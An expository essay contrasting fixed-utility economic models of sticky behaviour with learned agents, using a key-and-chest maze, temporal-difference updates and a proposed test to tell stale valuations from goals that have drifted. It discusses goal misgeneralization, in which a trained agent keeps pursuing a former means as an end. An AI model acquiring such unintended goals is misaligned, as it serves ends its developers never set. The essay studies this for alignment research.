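# Fixed utility in economic models of sticky behaviour, and why learned agents may differ

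## Ends, means and stored valuations

Sticky behaviour is behaviour that lags behind the facts. For example, a shop may keep last year's price although its costs have risen, or a saver may keep paying into a pension at the rate an employer chose ten years ago. Economists mostly explain such lags by the attention needed to find things out and the effort needed to revise a plan, which lead people and firms to do both only occasionally. They assume that the underlying goals do not lag. The shop wanted profit all along, and the saver wanted a comfortable old age. On this view, only the information, the plan or some estimate fell behind, and anyone who worked the whole thing out afresh would correct the behaviour.

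That assumption is less safe for a learned agent, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a utility function that someone wrote into it. Such an agent may come to value something because it is useful, then go on wanting it for its own sake after it stops being useful. An observer would see much the same persistence whether the agent's values had changed or stayed fixed. Telling the two cases apart takes a few concepts from economics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial, error and reward.

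An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent ultimately wants it. An end is something the agent wants for its own sake, and a means is something it wants for what it leads to. The literature also calls these terminal and instrumental goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice fits both explanations, but a change of circumstances can distinguish them. If she were offered ice cream as healthy as the vegetables, she would have a reason to switch only if she had been eating the vegetables for her health.

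### Keys, chests and a coin

This example uses a small maze and invented numbers. Each run starts at a fork. The left path leads to a key and then to a locked chest that the key opens, and the right path leads to a coin. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the chest, 0.3 for the coin and nothing for the key, and the run ends at the chest or the coin. Researchers have trained real agents in larger mazes of this sort, as in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the keys in such a maze as having no intrinsic value but having instrumental value, because collecting a chest requires one.

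Reward is the signal that training increases. What the trained agent wants is a separate matter: it may want the reward, or the chests that earned it, or something else that happened to be nearby. A policy assigns an action to each situation, or state, in which the agent can find itself. And a value function estimates the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards. It satisfies the equation

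V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]

where r(s) is the reward in state s, s′ is the state that comes next, E is the average over the states that might come next under the agent's policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Let γ be 0.9. The open chest is worth 1, since the run ends there. Holding the key is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The coin is worth 0.3. So the key, which never earns anything, has three times the value of the coin, which does. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, observe that reinforcement-learning models in practice often treat states of high reward as end goals and states of high value as subgoals. Here the chest is the end goal and the key is the subgoal.

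The agent does not begin with these numbers. It learns them, and the standard way goes back to Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Older methods waited for the final outcome and compared it with the prediction. Sutton's methods compare each prediction with the next one. After every step the agent applies the temporal-difference update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

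in which the bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the step size α fixes how much of the gap the agent closes. Set α to 0.5, start every estimate at zero and send the agent left a few times. After the first run the open chest stands at 0.5 and the key still at 0, because when the agent moved on from the key it did not yet know that chests were any good. After the second run the key stands at 0.225, after the third at 0.45, and with more runs it closes in on 0.9. Value seeps backwards from the chest to whatever reliably comes before it.

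From then on the agent can look the number up. The number is now a stored valuation (many writers say "cached"), meaning a value estimate that the agent keeps from earlier experience and reuses without working it out again. Storing the value saves computation, but the stored number carries no information about why it is 0.9 or how it relates to chests.

Now suppose someone changes the locks, so that no key opens any chest. An agent that plans has a model of what leads to what, so it can work out that the key now leads to a shut chest, which earns nothing. The key is therefore worth 0, and the coin is the better choice. From here on, to refresh means to recompute a stored belief, rule or valuation from current facts and the agent's ends. An agent that only looks up stored numbers finds 0.9 for the key and 0.3 for the coin, goes left, meets a shut chest and halves its estimate for the key to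 0.45. That is still higher than the coin's value, so it goes left again. It turns right only on the third run, after the key's value has fallen to 0.225. With a smaller step size of 0.1, it would make eleven useless trips for the key before trying the coin. The agent's ends do not change during those eleven trips. Its valuation of the key is stale, meaning that it is out of date but a refresh would correct it.

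### Four places where behaviour can be out of date

The same left turn at the fork can have other sources.

| Place | In the maze | After the locks change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Keys open chests | The agent has not noticed the new locks |
| Rule | At the fork, go left | The agent knows about the locks but has not revised its rule |
| Stored valuation | Holding the key is worth 0.9 | The agent knows about the locks but still looks up the old number |
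| Utility | Chests and coins count, keys do not | Keys have come to count for something in themselves |

Economic models of stickiness let beliefs, decision rules or stored valuations go out of date. In models of rational inattention, information takes effort to obtain, so the agent chooses how much to gather before acting and its beliefs lag. In models of sticky rules, people revise a decision rule, a plan or a price only occasionally. In other models, people act on valuations kept from the past. The utility function stays fixed in all of these models, so updating whatever is out of date restores the right behaviour, however difficult the update may be.

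The fourth row is different because a refresh computes from the agent's ends, and if keys have become one of those ends, the refreshed answer will still be to fetch the key. This is an altered goal, a former means that the agent still pursues after a full refresh because it has become an end. It is out of date only by the standard of the original objective, which the stored valuation was first learned to serve, and is not a mistake by the agent's present standard.

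The list of four omits how an agent frames its options. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law, later became an atheist, and still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?". Aronowitz argues that the old values survive in how Masha divides up her options, and that in this sense she still holds them. Even if she does not, the case suggests that a full refresh has to update the questions an agent asks as well as its numbers. Otherwise, the agent might recompute every number over an old list of options. If it only ever asks at the fork whether to take the short or the long path to the key, it will not consider the coin.

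A learned agent may differ from the economist's agent because nobody writes a utility function into it. In the economist's model, the utility function is given, and any valuation the agent stores remains an estimate of something in that function. Training, by contrast, favours whatever behaviour earns reward. As long as keys keep leading to chests, an agent that wants only chests and an agent that also wants keys may do the same things and earn the same reward. The reward signal does little to separate them because, as Aronowitz points out, reward is just a number attached to a moment, whereas a utility function attaches to outcomes. A valuation that began as a forecast of chests could therefore become part of what the agent wants. The maze shows only that this idea is coherent, and it would take argument and experiment to establish whether training does this and under what conditions.

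It also need not be all or nothing. Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation, β, between 0 and 1. Up to shifting and rescaling, a function conflates reward and value if it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

They had in mind an AI system that learns a person's goals from her choices and mistakes some of her means for ends, but the formula applies equally well to an agent's own wants. If V is held at its values from before the locks changed, the key counts for 0.9β in itself, while the coin stays at 0.3. After a complete refresh, this agent still goes left if β is more than a third, and turns right like the other agents if β is less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a similar mixture, a goal that gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η lies between 0 and 1. Its experiments never use that mixture as the training reward, but an agent might still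 arrive at it as a goal.

### The separating test

A test for telling a stale agent from an altered one follows from the definitions. An experimenter makes keys useless, ensures the agent knows this, gives it time to replan, and returns it to the fork. If the agent was acting on an outdated belief, rule or stored valuation, it now takes the coin. If it still goes for the key, and gives up something to get it, an altered goal becomes a serious explanation.

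The result doesn't show what an agent wants unless the agent has had time to replan. The look-up agent above wants only chests and coins but still makes two or eleven pointless trips, and someone who saw only the first trip could not tell it from an agent that wants keys. Animal psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, by Gershman, Markman and Otto, describes the classic case, in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar and experimenters then paired the sugar with illness, away from the lever. Rats with ordinary training pressed less afterwards, but rats with a great deal of training kept pressing. The usual interpretation is that the heavily trained rats pressed out of habit, without considering what the lever now led to, which explains their behaviour without assuming that they had come to value pressing itself.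 *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses the same criterion, treating a habit as responding that persists whatever the outcome is currently worth.

In people, researchers can observe that refreshing stored valuations takes time. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes the general design, called reward revaluation, in which people learn a route to a reward, experience a change near the end of it, and then go back to the start. In the version by Gershman and colleagues, students chose between two pictures, A paying 2 cents and B paying 1, and nearly all settled on A. Separately, while counting tones to occupy their attention, they learned that the screen behind B held prizes of 10 and 25 cents, against 1 or 2 cents behind A. Then they chose between the pictures again. Those who went straight on picked B 40% of the time, while those who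 first listened to piano music for three minutes, with no further information, picked it 54% of the time. The last round paid only for the first choice, so the correct answer was still A. The experiment therefore shows new information reaching old valuations during a rest, but it does not show people choosing better. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* gives clearer evidence of better choices. Its subjects learned of a change in rewards just before a rest. The moves they favoured afterwards overlapped only 14% with those they had favoured before, compared with 53% across the other rests, and the new moves suited the new rewards.

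The agent also has to learn of the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when experimenters fail to devalue an outcome properly, they mistake goal-directed actions for habits. It is easy to make the same mistake in the maze, because an agent that has met one shut chest may reasonably blame a bad key.

The kind of change also matters. Changing the locks breaks the link between key and chest, whereas emptying the chests would keep the link but remove the prize. Some learners store a summary of where each state usually leads. They adjust at once when a prize loses its value, but they have to follow the route to discover that a link is broken. People also adapt less fully to changed links than to changed prizes. The test with useless keys is therefore harder for an agent with outdated valuations than the classic test with spoiled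 sugar, and it should allow more time for replanning.

The test's sensitivity also depends on the value of the coin the agent gives up for the key. With a coin worth 0.3, the test misses any agent whose β is below a third. A coin worth 0.05 would detect agents with a β down to about 0.06. If the agent gives up nothing, however, the test fails, because an agent with no interest in keys might still pick one up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this last case. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steered through a grid with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. It collected the key in 67% of runs. That looks like a pull towards keys, but an agent indifferent between the paths would also have collected the key some of the time.

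Their other grid comes nearer to the separating test. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. In the other, they removed the door, so the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its moves off the best route were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. That would fit a stale rule about as well as an altered goal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The model could see the whole grid, but its instructions still described keys as unlocking doors, and the experimenters had set its reasoning effort to low. To turn this into the separating test, one would tell the model that the key does nothing, let it reason for as long as it likes, and count again how often it picks up the key.

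## What inattention and sticky-rule models store

Like the agent in the maze, the agents in these economic models store something from one decision to the next. In rational inattention, the agent stores a belief about the world. It stores a plan in the sticky-information model, a price in Calvo's pricing model, and an opinion about the best action in a more recent model of costly reasoning. The models also differ in what makes the agent reconsider and in where they apply the fixed utility function.

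### Rational inattention

People have access to far more information than they can take in. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled this by assuming that a person's observations can affect her actions only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information per unit of time. He showed that in a standard control problem this limit can have much the same effect as an adjustment cost, making behaviour sluggish even when nothing physical slows it.

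Sims fixed the capacity. The version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, treat as the benchmark puts a price on information instead. The agent chooses what to learn, and then how to act, so as to maximise

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(x; y)

where x is the state of the world, y is the action, U is the utility function, I is the mutual information between state and action, and λ is the price of a unit of information. The difference matters when the stakes change, because an agent that pays by the unit can buy more information for a big decision and an agent with a fixed capacity cannot.

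Mutual information rests on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. If the possible states have probabilities P(x), the entropy is

H(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

which is zero for someone who is certain and largest when all the states are equally likely. Mutual information is the average amount by which entropy falls once one knows the action:

I(x; y) = H(x) − E[H(x|y)]

When information is costly, an agent never learns a distinction it will not act on. Its action therefore carries everything it chose to learn, so we can measure what it has learned by what it does. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) interpret the cost in terms of yes-or-no questions. If the agent learns by asking such questions, each at the same cost, the total cost is proportional to the number of questions it expects to need.

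For a choice among separate options with payoffs v(1), v(2) and so on, they proved that the best strategy is to choose option i with probability

P(i|v) = p(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σⱼ p(j) exp(v(j)/λ)

Here p(i) is how often the agent picks option i, averaged over all the states it thinks possible. The agent also sets these averages optimally, and they depend on its prior beliefs and on λ, but not on the actual payoffs. If the options look alike beforehand, the averages are equal and cancel, which leaves the logit formula economists had long used for choices. When λ is zero, nothing limits what the agent can learn, so it always picks the best option. If λ is infinite, it learns nothing and picks whatever looked best beforehand.

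In the maze, left is worth 0.9 if keys still open chests and 0 if they do not, while right is worth 0.3 either way. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that keys still work. Finding out for certain would remove 0.325 units of entropy (using natural logarithms, so that a fair coin toss has 0.69). It would gain the agent 0.03 on average, since one time in ten it would take the coin instead of a useless key. With λ at 0.3, a full check costs about 0.10, and even a partial check costs more than it gains. The agent therefore goes left every time, whether or not the locks have changed, and would start checking only if it put the chance of new locks above about one in three. With λ at 0.1, a full check still costs slightly more than it gains, but a partial check is worthwhile. The agent then goes left in 47% of the cases in which the locks have changed. Tripling every reward has the same effect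 as cutting λ from 0.3 to 0.1, because only the ratio of payoff to cost enters the formula.

A partial look can also reinforce a mistaken belief. Whenever this second agent goes left because of the look, its confidence that keys work rises from 90% to 95%, and it keeps that belief until a shut chest corrects it.

Matějka and McKay rewrite their formula so that the averages p(i) act as a bonus, λ log p(i), added to each option's payoff. In the example, this favours left by 0.29. An agent that knew all about the locks, chose by the plain logit formula with the same λ, and counted a key as worth 0.29 in itself would go left exactly as often as the inattentive agent, whether or not keys work. No amount of data on those choices could distinguish the agent with a stale belief from the agent with an altered goal, but the separating test would. The inattentive agent's bonus depends on its prior belief,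 so it disappears once the agent learns of the new locks, while the other agent still goes left 47% of the time.

Agents with fixed utility can behave more oddly than this. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can make the agent more likely to choose an existing one, because the new option changes what is worth finding out. This cannot happen in any model where people have fixed tastes plus random noise, and an observer might well mistake it for a change of taste. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, found that limited capacity pushes agents towards a small set of distinct actions, which they repeat when the same problem recurs. For example, a shop free to charge any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price.

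This agent stores a belief and updates it when it expects looking to be worth the attention required. The same utility appears in both the payoffs v(i) and the decision about what to look at.

One objection is that an agent too limited to follow the news could hardly solve this optimisation problem. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the model describes repeated decisions, for which an agent can work out once what deserves attention, or learn it from experience, and then apply the lesson many times. They concede that the model suits quick, one-off decisions less well. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day, for example, knows which lines to read. This habit is also stored from the past and can go stale if other lines of the CV begin to matter, so a thorough refresh would have to update the manager's habit of attention as well as the belief.

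### Sticky information

Mankiw and Reis (2002), in *Sticky Information versus Sticky Prices*, wanted to explain why inflation is so slow to respond to monetary policy. In their model every firm sets its price afresh each quarter, but only some firms gather new information and work out a new path of prices. The others carry on along the path they worked out earlier. A firm that last updated j quarters ago charges

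E_{t−j}[p*_t]

which is the best price for today, p*, as the firm forecast it j quarters ago. What the firm stores is therefore a plan with a forecast inside it. Its price may change every quarter while the plan behind the price is years old.

Each firm updates at random, with the same probability every quarter however long it has waited. Mankiw and Reis set that probability at 25%, so firms update once a year on average. They attribute the delay to the cost of getting information or of working out what to do with it, and they lean towards the second explanation. Most people can easily learn what the central bank is doing, but working out what it means for their own prices is harder, so they do it once in a while and otherwise follow the old plan, which usually costs them little.

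The evidence Mankiw and Reis cite is suggestive. A case study of a large manufacturer found that printing and distributing price lists accounted for far less of the cost of changing prices than gathering information, deciding, negotiating and communicating. Christopher Carroll compared the inflation forecasts of professionals with those of the general public and estimated that the public closes almost exactly 25% of the gap every three months. But the case study covers one firm, and Carroll's survey measures what the public expects, not how firms set prices. Carroll also found that the public catches up faster when the news carries more stories about inflation. Mankiw and Reis acknowledge that a constant probability of updating cannot account for this.

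Other economists have derived the timing instead of assuming it. According to Barilla (2025), Reis (2006) derived inattentive behaviour from a fixed cost of observing. Barilla's *When and what to learn in a changing world* combines a fixed cost of this kind with the free choice of what to learn that Sims introduced. Her decision-maker faces a world that flips at random between two states. Between looks, the decision-maker's belief drifts back towards the long-run average, because she knows the world may have changed since she last looked. In the long run she either stops looking or looks at regular intervals, each time her uncertainty reaches a set level. A more volatile world need not make her look more often, because there is more to learn but what she learns goes out of date sooner.

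Prices across the economy adjust more slowly than firms refresh their plans. Mankiw and Reis consider a sudden, permanent 10% fall in total spending, which should eventually lower prices by 10%. After four rounds of updating, 68% of firms have refreshed their plans, but the model's solution implies that 82% of the fall in prices is still to come. After twelve rounds, 97% of firms have refreshed, and about a quarter of the fall remains. Prices lag because a firm's best price depends mostly on what other firms charge. A firm that knows all about the fall in spending cuts its price only a little, because a deep cut would reduce its profit while its competitors' prices are still high. It is already charging its most profitable price, though an outsider might think it inattentive or stubborn. The firm aims to maximize profit throughout, and the price that does so falls further only as other firms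 update.

### Calvo pricing

The older model that Mankiw and Reis hoped to replace goes back to Guillermo Calvo (1983). In both models, chance selects a fraction of firms each quarter, but in Calvo's, each firm stores only a price, and the selected firms may change it. The others keep their old price, even if they know it is wrong.

If 25% of firms reset their prices each quarter, the share still charging an old price after n quarters is 0.75ⁿ. That is about 32% after a year and 3% after three years. The average price lasts a year, but some last much longer, because a firm that has already waited two years is no more likely to reset next quarter than a firm that reset yesterday.

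A firm that does get its turn does not aim at today's best price. It knows that it may be stuck with the new price for a while, so it sets

0.25 × Σⱼ 0.75ʲ E_t[p*_{t+j}]

where j runs from zero upwards. This is an average of the best prices for now and later, with less weight on quarters that the price is less likely to survive into. If the best price is climbing by 1% a quarter, the firm sets its price 3% above today's best. Someone who checked its price the next morning would find a gap between actual and ideal immediately after a refresh. The gap is deliberate. The firm has chosen the most profitable price it can, given that it cannot change it at will.

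Whether firms store prices or plans changes what happens in the models when a central bank brings inflation down. Suppose spending has been growing by 10% a year and abruptly stops growing. In Calvo's model, the firms that reset their prices know inflation is over, so inflation falls immediately and output does not fall. If the bank announces the policy two years ahead, there is a boom. In the sticky-information model, most firms keep raising prices according to their old plans, which causes a recession that is deepest after six quarters and lasts about five years. Announcing the policy two years ahead cuts the total loss of output to about a fifth, because many firms have revised their plans by the time it starts. Mankiw and Reis cite a study by Laurence Ball in which output fell below trend in 27 of 28 disinflations across nine countries. This is evidence against the simple form of Calvo's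 model. It is weaker evidence for stored plans, because other models also predict recessions and national figures do not show what individual firms store.

In both models, the firm wants profit before and after the shock, and that goal alone determines the best price p*. For the question of what firms want, this shared assumption matters more than the differences between the models.

### Costly reasoning and learning traps

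A household may know its income, its savings and the interest rate exactly and still have no clear idea how much to spend this month. Ilut and Valchev (2023) model this difficulty in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*. Their agent knows its utility function, the options open to it, how the world evolves and the current state. It does not know the best policy function, c*, which assigns the best action c*(y) to each state y, and it has to think to learn about it.

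Thinking about the current state yields a noisy signal of the right answer:

signal = c*(y) + noise

More effort makes the noise smaller. The agent remembers its past signals along with the situations in which it thought of them, and uses them to guess the best action in new situations. Ilut and Valchev describe its beliefs by a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. For any set of states, the agent's beliefs about the best actions follow a joint normal distribution, and before it has done any thinking the covariance between the best actions in two states y and y′ is

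σ² exp(−ψ(y − y′)²)

where σ² is its initial uncertainty and ψ sets how quickly the resemblance between situations fades with distance. An insight about one state therefore says a lot about similar states and almost nothing about very different ones. They borrow the language of psychology here. The remembered guess plays the part of quick intuition, often called System 1, and fresh thinking plays the part of deliberation, or System 2.

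The agent wants its action close to the best one. It minimises the expected squared error plus κ times the logarithm of the factor by which thinking reduces its uncertainty. The solution is a threshold. If the variance of its guess is already at or below κ, it does not think at all and acts on the guess. If the variance is higher, it thinks until the variance comes down to κ, and it gives the new signal a weight of

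1 − κ/(variance before thinking)

If the initial variance is 1 and κ is 0.25, an agent in a wholly new situation thinks hard and gives its new signal a weight of 0.75. Next it meets a situation in which the best action has a prior correlation of 0.9 with the best action in the first. The variance of its guess there is only 0.39, so it thinks a little and gives the new signal a weight of 0.36. After that, the variance for any situation halfway between the two is about 0.20, which is below the threshold, so the agent acts out of habit there without thinking. It will think again only in a situation unlike any it has met.

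The threshold responds to how unsure the agent feels, so a confident mistake does not trigger a refresh. Ilut and Valchev have to assume that the agent can tell how unsure it is without effort. If deciding whether to think took effort, the agent would first have to decide whether to make that effort, and so on.

In the model, mistakes of this sort cancel out across many people, provided that nobody's actions affect the situations they face. Otherwise, they can create what Ilut and Valchev call a learning trap. For a trap to exist, the agent must be confident in its rule around some state, and the rule must keep bringing the agent back to that state after small disturbances. For example, someone who overestimates how much she can afford to spend will run down her savings until she reaches her borrowing limit. She stays there because a small windfall only returns her to a level of wealth she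 has seen many times before, which gives her no reason to reconsider her spending. Someone who underestimated what she could spend would grow richer, reach unfamiliar levels of wealth and start to reconsider, so her error would not last.

The 2020 version of *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* simulates an economy in which households spend 29 cents of an extra dollar on average, compared with 5 cents in the same economy with perfect reasoning. The richest fifth spend 15 cents, compared with 4. When Ilut and Valchev instead let households know the best policy but make random slips, the errors largely cancel out. They chose the cost of thinking so that the poorest fifth would hold roughly no wealth, as in the United States, so the poverty in the simulation is not independent evidence for the model. The spending of the rich is better evidence, since they did not fit the model to it.

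Another of their simulations comes close to the separating test. They suddenly make everything the households have learned about c* useless but leave tastes unchanged. The households start thinking again, and the share of extra income they spend drops sharply. Their high spending had come from stored conclusions, not from a love of spending. This is true by construction in a simulation, but it shows what to look for elsewhere. For real people, Ilut and Valchev gather studies in which people reconsider their habits after a disruption. For instance, people who move house rethink how they travel, and loan officers who meet surprising information about borrowers revise how they judge them and lend better. The loan officers are the stronger case because moving house also changes the journey itself, so someone who had never stopped thinking might change her route too.

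Barilla also uses the term "learning trap", but for nearly the opposite condition. In that model, a person knows so little that a single look would not be worthwhile, so she never starts learning. With better information at the outset, she would have kept learning forever. Ilut and Valchev's spender stops because she feels she knows enough. In either trap, a stale belief or rule can last a lifetime without any change in the person's goals.

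The agent in this model stores past conclusions about how to act and refreshes them when a situation is unfamiliar. Ilut and Valchev relate their two modes of thought to the contrast in reinforcement learning between looking up a stored value and planning, but their agent remembers best guesses at actions, not estimates of value. Utility's role is to define c*, the function the agent is reasoning about.

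### The same target every time

One example can illustrate all four models. A shop that charges y when the best price is x loses (x − y)². It expects the best price to be 10, with a variance of 1, but then its costs rise, which raises the best price to 12.

Under rational inattention the shop must find out about its costs. Maćkowiak and colleagues solve this case, and in the present numbers the shop moves its price, on average, by a fraction

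1 − λ/2

of the change, or not at all if λ is above 2. With λ at 0.5 the fraction is 0.75, so the shop charges 11.50 on average. The costly-reasoning shop sees its costs and wonders what to charge, and its weight on fresh thinking is 1 − κ. With κ at 0.25 it too charges 11.50 on average. The formulas are the same when κ is half of λ, and the models differ only in where they put the uncertainty. As attention or thought becomes cheaper, both prices approach 12.

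In the other two models a single shop charges either 10 or 12, and time does the work. If a quarter of shops update each quarter, the average price is 10.50 after one quarter, 11.37 after a year and 11.94 after three. (This assumes that the best price stays at 12 and does not depend on what other shops charge.)

Now suppose that a shop has become attached to the old price for its own sake. It minimises

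(1 − w)(x − y)² + w(10 − y)²

where w is the strength of the attachment. Its best price is (1 − w)x + 10w, and with w at 0.25 that is once again 11.50. This shop knows its costs, has thought the matter through, and may change its price whenever it likes. Cheaper information does not move it, nor does time.

In the four economic models, the old price of 10 affects what the shop charges only through what the shop has stored, so a full refresh removes the 10 from the calculation and closes the gap. For the attached shop, the 10 is part of the utility function, so it re-enters the calculation at every refresh. Even with fixed utility, the past can affect present circumstances, as with the overspender who reconsiders but is still poor.

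Refreshing closes the gap in these models because economists define the target so that it does not depend on the agent's history. This result is not an empirical finding about shops or households.

| Model | What it stores | What triggers a refresh | Where utility enters and stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | A belief about the state of the world | A look is worth its cost | In the payoffs, and so in what is worth learning |
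| Sticky information | A plan and the forecast behind it | Chance, or in later versions a fixed cost of looking | In profit, which defines the best price |
| Calvo pricing | A price | Chance | In profit, over the time the price is likely to last |
| Costly reasoning | Past conclusions about the best action | An unfamiliar situation | In the definition of the best policy |

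## Economic models that store valuations

The agents in these four models remember beliefs, plans, prices or best guesses at actions. Unlike the maze agent, which remembered that holding the key was worth 0.9, they don't remember what a situation is worth. But some economists have modelled households and firms that do, so trained systems are not the only agents that store valuations. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) presents temporal-difference learning, the method from the maze, to macroeconomists as a way for people in a model to learn from experience.

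### Planning a few moves ahead

Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, starts from the way the best chess and go programs choose a move. No program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so these programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score each position where they stop, using a value function learned beforehand from many real or simulated games. The program plays the first move of the best line, then searches again at its next turn.

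Looking up a stored value is quick, but no program has met every position, so its value function has to estimate a position's value from a few features. Search can use every detail of the board, but the computation it needs grows rapidly with each further move. Woodford points out that a program with a perfect value function would not need to look beyond its next move. When the value function is imperfect, search can override the stored values. A chess program that has learned to value its queen highly will still give the queen up if its search finds a forced checkmate. The program chooses moves by whether they win, as far ahead as it can search, and beyond that point it relies on what has usually led to winning.

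Woodford's household plans its spending in this way. It chooses what to spend now and in each of the next k periods so as to maximise

E[Σⱼ βʲ u(C_{t+j}) + β^{k+1} v(B_{t+k+1})]

where j runs from 0 to k. Here C is spending, u is the utility of one period's spending, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. B is the wealth the household will have left when the plan runs out, and v(B) is its stored estimate of all the utility it can expect from then on. The household carries out only the first period of the plan, then makes a new one.

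The household plans within its horizon using everything it knows, including the central bank's announcements. Its stored valuation v depends only on wealth, so announcements about policy beyond the horizon do not change v.

The household revises v as a by-product of planning. While making its plan, it also works out the highest total it could expect if it had started with some other level of wealth B. Call this v_est(B). It then moves the stored value part of the way towards the new estimate:

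v(B) ← v(B) + γ[v_est(B) − v(B)]

where γ is the step size. The update has the same form as in the maze, except that the new estimate comes from a plan and not from a single step. If conditions stay constant, Woodford notes, v converges to the value that a perfect planner would calculate.

### A deposit that stops paying

Suppose a household either has a bank deposit or does not. The deposit pays interest of 2 a year, which the household spends. The household can also cash in the deposit at any time and spend a one-off 10. Utility is the amount spent, β is 0.9, and any other income is the same with or without the deposit. Keeping the deposit for ever is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + ... = 20. The household has learned this, so it stores a value of 20 for having the deposit and 0 for not having it.

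Then the interest falls permanently to 0.5 a year, and the household knows it. Keeping the deposit forever is now worth only 5, so after a full refresh the household would cash it in at once. But if it plans only one year ahead, keeping the deposit seems worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5, against 10 for cashing it in, so the household keeps it. The 0.5 is utility at the new interest rate, and the other 18 comes from the valuation stored under the old rate.

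With γ at 0.5, the stored value falls to 19.25 after the first year and 18.54 after the second. The household keeps the deposit for twenty years and cashes it in during the twenty-first. Correction is slow because each new estimate consists mostly of the old one. Planning further ahead speeds it up, since more of the estimate then comes from actual interest:

| Years the household plans | What keeping the deposit seems to be worth at first | Years it keeps the deposit |
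|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.50 | 20 |
| 5 | 13.86 | 3 |
| 11 | 9.71 | 0 |

The one-year planner has only ever valued spending, though for twenty years an onlooker might take it for a miser who loves having money in the bank. The disappointing interest eventually lowers its stored value enough for it to act.

### Old values in new conditions

A change in an entire economy is harder to learn about, especially if nobody has seen one like it. Woodford and Xie (2019), in *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited*, simulate a financial crisis after a long period of stability. Interest rates hit zero, so the central bank cannot cut them further. Households and firms understand the crisis as far ahead as they plan, but beyond that they use values they learned in normal times. Woodford and Xie assume that these values cannot adjust to a shock that people have little experience with.

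In this case the outdated values soften the slump. Even when everyone plans ten years ahead, output falls only a little more than half as far as it would under perfect foresight. People with perfect foresight cut back more today because they respond to all the bad years that might still follow, including the distant ones that people with a limited horizon leave out.

Another of their simulations isolates the effect of stored values. A central bank promises to make up for any shortfall in prices during a crisis by allowing higher inflation afterwards. In one version it makes this promise only once the crisis has begun, while in the other it has always followed such a rule, so people have already learned values that take account of a shortfall. The bank's policy during and after the crisis is the same in both versions, and people expect it. With perfect foresight, the outcomes would be identical.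 When people plan only a few quarters ahead, prices and output fall considerably less under the long-standing rule, entirely because of the values people learned before the crisis. The difference almost disappears when they plan five years or more ahead.

Woodford and Xie hold the stored values fixed for the length of a crisis. That assumption would be odd for a permanent change, such as the one in Woodford's earlier paper, where the central bank promises to keep its interest rate below normal for ever. If v never adjusted, households would spend too much indefinitely, because they would still value savings as they did under the old policy. Woodford therefore lets them learn, and the economy becomes unstable. Households discover that extra savings are worth less than they thought, so they spend more. This raises inflation, which reduces the real return on savings and makes them worth even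 less. Each revision changes the value that households are trying to learn, and inflation keeps accelerating until the bank abandons its promise. The lone saver with a deposit did not face this problem, because its choices did not affect the interest rate.

There is some evidence for this kind of model. Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2022), in *Short-Term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, estimated it and found that it outperformed other behavioural models and versions with rational expectations, in which people's forecasts are correct on average. According to Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2025), in *Optimal Monetary Policy with Uncertain Private Sector Foresight*, one of the models it outperformed uses habit persistence, a common way to explain sluggish spending by making the utility of today's spending depend on past spending. So slowly changing valuations can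 account for some inertia that economists had attributed to tastes. However, a good fit to national totals doesn't show how any particular household decides.

### The worth of one more unit

A saver deciding whether to put aside another pound does not need to know what all her savings are worth, only what that pound would add. Economists call this a shadow price. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Agent-level Adaptive Learning*, describe it as the derivative, or slope, of the value function. Their earlier paper, *Learning to Optimize* (2015), builds a learner around it. In each period the agent goes through four steps:

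1. It forecasts what one more unit of the state, such as savings, will be worth tomorrow.
2. It chooses its action so that the cost of doing slightly more today equals the discounted gain it forecasts.
3. It works out what one more unit was worth today, by adding the immediate effect on its payoff to the discounted worth of what the unit leaves for tomorrow.
4. It uses this figure to revise the equation with which it forecasts.

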